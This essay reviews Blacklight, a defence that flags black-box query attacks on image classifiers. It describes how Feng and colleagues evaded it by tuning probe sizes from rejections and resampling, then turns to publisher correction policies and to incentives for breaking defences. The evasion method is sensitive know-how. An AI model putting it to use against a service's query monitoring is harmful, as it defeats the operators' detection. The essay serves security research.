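Blacklight protects a classifier that outsiders can use only by sending it images, such as an online labelling service. An outside attacker can't compute gradients directly but can estimate them by sending many slightly different copies of one image and comparing the answers, which often takes thousands of queries. Ordinary users rarely send so many near-identical images, so a service that stores past queries can detect the attack.

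Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a defence that banned any account that sent too many similar images. Carlini and Wagner had themselves broken an earlier defence, defensive distillation. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, pointed out that a banned attacker can defeat the 2019 defence by opening another account. In their example, the attacker sent 328 queries and got answers to 322 of them.

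Blacklight ignores accounts and compares each new image with all recent ones, in four steps:

1. It rounds the image's brightness values to multiples of 50, on a scale from 0 to 255, so that most small changes disappear.
2. It slides a window across the image, 20 values wide for CIFAR-10, and computes a hash for each position. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any value in the window changes.
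3. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. The computation includes a secret random number, so attackers can't work out fingerprints for themselves.
4. If about half of the fingerprint matches that of an earlier image, it rejects the query.

Li and colleagues, from the University of Chicago group that later built Glaze, tested Blacklight against eight attacks. They reported that it usually detected an attack within two to nine queries, and that none of the attacks succeeded even when the attacker kept sending queries after earlier ones were rejected.

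In a draft of the paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) considered an adaptive attacker who stops after each rejection and waits for Blacklight to clear its memory, which they assumed it would do once a day. The fastest such attack would take 1,092 days, or about three years. They also tested adaptive attacks that disguised each query with random noise or small rotations. Weak disguises did not prevent detection, and strong ones usually ruined the attack.

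### Why larger changes worked

A reader can estimate the fingerprint's weakness from its settings. If brightness values are spread evenly, a change of 5 levels has a 10% chance of moving a value to a different multiple of 50. A window keeps its hash only if none of its 20 values moves, so random changes of 5 levels to every value would leave about 12% of hashes unchanged.

| Standard deviation of the noise, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Hashes that stay the same |
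|---|---|
| 0.001 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 1% |

An attacker who uses large enough changes can therefore avoid detection. The difficulty is to do so and still learn the gradient.

Suppose the classifier's score falls by 2 for each unit of brightening, a slope of −2. An attacker brightens a pixel by 0.001 as a probe and adds 0.05 of noise as a disguise, so the score falls by 0.102. If the attacker attributes the whole fall to the probe, the estimated slope is −102, which is useless. If the attacker instead brightens the pixel by 0.05 and adds no noise, the score falls by 0.1 and the estimate is −2, the correct slope. Both queries differ from the original image by about the same amount.

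Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, built their attack on larger probes. The attacker does not need to know how the defence measures similarity, because its rejections reveal which queries are too similar. The method has two parts:

- **Adapt.** The attacker sends a batch of probes of one size and counts the rejections. If there are too many, the next batch uses larger probes, and otherwise smaller ones. After about ten rounds, the attacker has the smallest size that usually gets through.
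- **Resample.** When the defence rejects a query during the attack, the attacker draws another at random and carries on.

For one of the attacks on CIFAR-10, the search covered noise levels from 0.05 to 0.5, although the budget for the finished adversarial example was only 0.05. Probes may exceed the budget because Li and colleagues' own definition of a successful attack limits only the finished example. But in one of their adaptive tests, they had counted the accumulated disguises against the budget and concluded that the attack was impractical.

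### What the new attack achieved

Feng and colleagues first ran six standard attacks on Blacklight with its original settings. None succeeded, which confirmed the designers' main finding. They then added the two new steps to each attack. The table shows success rates over 100 images and the average number of queries in a successful attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adapted | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adapted |
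|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 99% (1,540 queries) | 0% | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | 0% | 93% (218) | 0% | 84% (173) |
| HSJA | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 0% | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 0% | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | 0% | 81% (145) | 0% | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | 0% | 98% (3,302) | 0% | 38% (4,262) |

The lower ImageNet figures are weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker can choose the attack. A service could block NES and Square by returning only labels, since both need the classifier's scores, but SurFree needs only labels and succeeded on 93% of the ImageNet images.

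Blacklight does not force an attacker who adapts the probes to wait three years, though it does make attacks slightly more expensive. NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 model and about 1,500 against Blacklight. At commercial prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the difference is less than a dollar. The largest extra cost Feng and colleagues found was about $18.

They also tried simple repairs. A stricter threshold for similarity still let every attack succeed more than 63% of the time, and it raised the share of innocent images that Blacklight rejected from 0.2% to 0.9%. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems handle 300 million images a day; at that scale, the stricter setting would wrongly reject 2.7 million a day instead of 600,000. Two other kinds of fingerprint did no better, and a combination of Blacklight and a similar defence failed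 against 63% to 95% of attacks.

Another idea was to answer suspicious queries with random labels instead of rejecting them. Feng and colleagues did not test this, but they expect an attacker could recognise random answers by their pattern. An innocent user who sent the same photograph twice might also get a wrong label the second time.

Several of the same researchers later studied the trade-off between catching attacks and rejecting innocent queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of these defences can detect.

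The attack paper came out as a preprint in March 2023, seven months after Blacklight's conference, and ACM CCS published it that November. Both teams released their code, so readers could check the defence and the attack without the confusion over versions that surrounded Sabre. But in June 2026, the USENIX page for *Blacklight* still had no note about the attack, and the abstract still included the claim that Blacklight "prevents any attack from completing".

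### What publishers will correct

IEEE, ACM and USENIX have different rules for changing a published paper, and none has an obvious procedure for a defence that passed its designers' tests but failed someone else's.

IEEE tells conference authors that a published paper is part of the scientific record and "cannot be changed". If an author reports an error, IEEE will consider only whether updating the bibliographic details, such as an author's name, would solve the problem.

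Steve Haroz and Robert Kosara asked IEEE to correct their paper on the validity of scientific studies, in which they had misplaced some decimal points and misdescribed a false-positive rate. IEEE refused, and Haroz (2020) quotes its replies in *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections*. IEEE explained that each conference is a separate publication, with no later issue that could carry a correction, and that the proceedings are a "snapshot" of what people received at the event. It suggested submitting a corrected paper to another conference or journal.

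Haroz objected that the wrong version would stay online for others to cite. He also doubted that anyone would accept the new one, because IEEE requires substantial new technical material in a paper that builds on an earlier one. IEEE's suggestion of a new paper works better for a broken defence than for a misplaced decimal point, since a repaired defence may be new enough to publish. Papernot and McDaniel's 2017 paper on extending defensive distillation served much the same purpose, but someone who downloads the original 2016 paper still has to find the later one.

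IEEE does retract papers, and its guidance for editors lists plagiarism, multiple submission and fraudulent use of data as reasons. These are all misconduct, unlike a flawed attack program. Under the same guidance, a retracted article stays online with a notice. Under IEEE's *Post-Publication Policies*, removing a paper altogether is rarer still, for cases such as fraud, duplicates or a threat of legal action.

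A commenter on Haroz's post counted 7,499 IEEE retractions in a public database, most of them for conference papers. About 6,500 had little or no explanation. If that count is right, IEEE can attach notices to conference papers on a large scale, so its refusal to correct them is a matter of policy.

The ACM (2018) policy, last updated in 2022, offers a wider range of remedies. Authors can have a corrigendum, a note of their own mistake, placed beside the paper, but only if the mistake is minor and doesn't affect the conclusions. More serious errors call for a retraction, which ACM may issue for honest mistakes as well as for misconduct. ACM then stamps every page "Retracted", gives the reason and stops displaying the paper's download and citation counts. It also puts a button on papers that links to any corrections, retractions or expressions of concern.

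A broken defence doesn't fit these categories well. The failure usually changes the paper's main conclusion, which makes it too serious for a corrigendum, and only the authors can request one. ACM doesn't allow partial retractions, so if a paper describes a useful method but reports one false robustness figure, ACM has to retract the whole paper or leave it all in place.

Under its misconduct rules, USENIX can revoke a paper's acceptance, normally without disclosing the investigation. A separate policy from USENIX (2025) provides for an "errata slip" when misspelt author names are found too late. Neither policy covers results that turn out to be wrong.

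Publishers have left at least two broken defences unmarked. Neither Blacklight's page nor Sabre's dblp entry has a note about the break. Some other defence may still have been retracted or formally corrected. In the other cases covered here, the designers acknowledged the breaks themselves in other places, such as Papernot and McDaniel's later paper or a note on the Glaze team's website.

### Whether a broken defence should carry a notice

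There are good reasons to leave an honest but broken defence in the record. Readers often see a retraction as a sign of misconduct. AI-Guardian's designers shared their code with attackers, and designers who feared a retraction would have less reason to do the same. Attack papers are also hard to understand without the defences they refer to. Even Carlini, who criticised Sabre, expects most defences to fall to a new kind of attack eventually.

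Blacklight's measurements were sound, since Feng and colleagues got the same 0% as its designers when they ran the standard attacks. But its designers were wrong to conclude from them that no attack could succeed. MemGuard, which ACM published, is similar. Its designers may have correctly measured every attack they tried, but they did not try one that used only labels.

Sabre is different because a bug produced its main results, and its conclusions depend on them. Haroz's argument therefore applies more strongly to Sabre than to his own paper, which had a few slips that did not affect its conclusions. ACM's rules allow a retraction when there is clear evidence that errors have made the findings unreliable. But Sabre appeared at an IEEE conference, and IEEE's examples of grounds for retraction do not include honest error.

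A link from the defence's page to the attack would be enough in most cases. The publisher could add one without accusing anyone, and readers could judge the dispute for themselves. Attackers make mistakes too, so someone would have to decide which attacks deserve a link. For image classifiers, the publisher could have a third party check the altered images. IEEE S&P already publishes meta-reviews that can include criticism of a paper, but the committee writes them before publication, so they can't mention a later break.

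### Later citations and leaderboards

If a broken defence's paper carries no notice, readers have to learn about the break from later papers. Some later papers report such breaks. Li and colleagues, for example, introduce Blacklight with a list of earlier defences, including distillation, and warn that follow-up attacks defeated nearly all of them. Other papers give a misleading impression of competing defences, as when Sabre's designers compared it with a weak adversarially trained model.

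A citation count can't measure how often researchers treat broken defences as working, because every paper that attacks the defence Blacklight also cites it. Someone would have to read the sentence around each citation. The date matters too, since researchers writing in 2022 could not have known about an attack from 2023.

A leaderboard can keep a more current record than conference proceedings. RobustBench, the public ranking that uses AutoAttack, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest known accuracy under any attack. If someone finds a better attack, the maintainers can lower the second figure without retracting anything. They also flag models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

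However, RobustBench covers only image classifiers that have usable gradients and involve no randomness, because AutoAttack works best on those. Blacklight does not fit, since its protection comes from comparing queries rather than from the classifier. Privacy defences and detectors for prompt injection would need their own leaderboards. A ranking also depends on outsiders continuing to attack the listed models, and they need a reason to do so.

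### Incentives to attack and defend

Zhang argues that the field already rewards attacks too much and defences too little. The evidence is that 16 review papers on AI security together cite 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers.

| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 to 1 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 to 1 |

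The AI figure combines conferences with very different balances of attack and defence papers. In the sample, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each have slightly more defence papers than attack papers, while CVPR, a computer-vision conference, has more than four attack papers for every defence paper.

These ratios leave out rejected papers, so they do not show that security conferences are harder on defences. Suppose a conference accepts 60 of 300 attack papers and 30 of 100 defence papers. Its programme has two attack papers for every defence paper, even though it accepted 30% of the defences and only 20% of the attacks.

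The choice of reviews also affects the result. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Across all 16 reviews, the ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.40 to 1, counting a paper once for each review that cites it. Leaving out the review of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the one on certified robustness raises it to 1.92.

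The labels are also debatable. Zhang counts techniques against facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system. By that rule, even a privacy tool such as Fawkes would be an attack.

Zhang's argument about standards does not depend on the ratios. The argument is that an attack paper only has to show that one system fails under some conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and attackers without making the model much less useful. Carlini has almost the opposite complaint, that reviewers accept defences whose own figures show they can't work as claimed.

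Both complaints can be true, because Zhang's is about how much a defence paper has to prove and Carlini's is about how badly reviewers sometimes check the proof. A committee that can't tell a strong evaluation from a weak one will probably reject some sound defences for lacking one more experiment and accept some broken ones that look thorough. Better checking might help with both problems, but lowering the standard for defences would not fix them.

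Zhang's category of attack papers also combines attacks on ordinary models with attacks on published defences, which have different incentives. Reviewers value novelty, and a simple break such as Carlini's one-line edits to Sabre has little of it. Feng and colleagues needed a new method to break Blacklight, which gave them more to offer a conference. Other researchers have used known techniques but made a larger contribution by attacking nine, twelve or thirteen defences in one paper. The easiest breaks may therefore be the hardest to publish at a leading conference, even though they reveal the worst failures of review.

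Carlini writes that he has spent nearly a quarter of his life breaking defences. He understood why the work fell to him when the field was small, but by 2024 he thought hundreds or even thousands of people could do it. He was surprised that dozens of them weren't racing to attack each new defence at the main conferences.

### Replication papers and free dinners

For its 2026 conference, USENIX invited replication papers, which "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results". It also welcomed studies of why earlier results fail to replicate. An attack on a single defence could have qualified even if it used an old technique, because its contribution would be a check on a published result rather than a new method.

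USENIX withdrew the invitation in its 2027 call, which lists "No Replication submissions" among its main changes and gives no reason. Authors can still submit reviews that organise and analyse earlier research, a format that suits a study of many defences better than an attack on one. The 2026 call allowed these reviews to include new experiments on previous solutions.

Dropping replication papers leaves more of the checking to artifact evaluation, which is a poor substitute. Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues (2025) distinguish reproducing an experiment from testing whether its finding holds under other conditions, which they call replication. They examined two papers that had won awards for their artifacts and concluded that exact reproduction is often impossible, although replication still allowed useful comparisons. For a defence, other conditions include a stronger attacker. Rerunning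 Blacklight's original tests would have confirmed the 0%, and a different attack was needed to show how little that figure meant.

Carlini's offer of dinner to anyone who breaks a new defence before he does is a much smaller incentive. The defence's main claim must be protection against adversarial examples. Malware classifiers and detectors of faked images don't count, and neither would a privacy defence such as HAMP. The attacker should email him the attack with the subject line "YOU OWE ME DINNER". He asks people not to rush, and says he will probably still buy dinner for a good attack that arrives after his.
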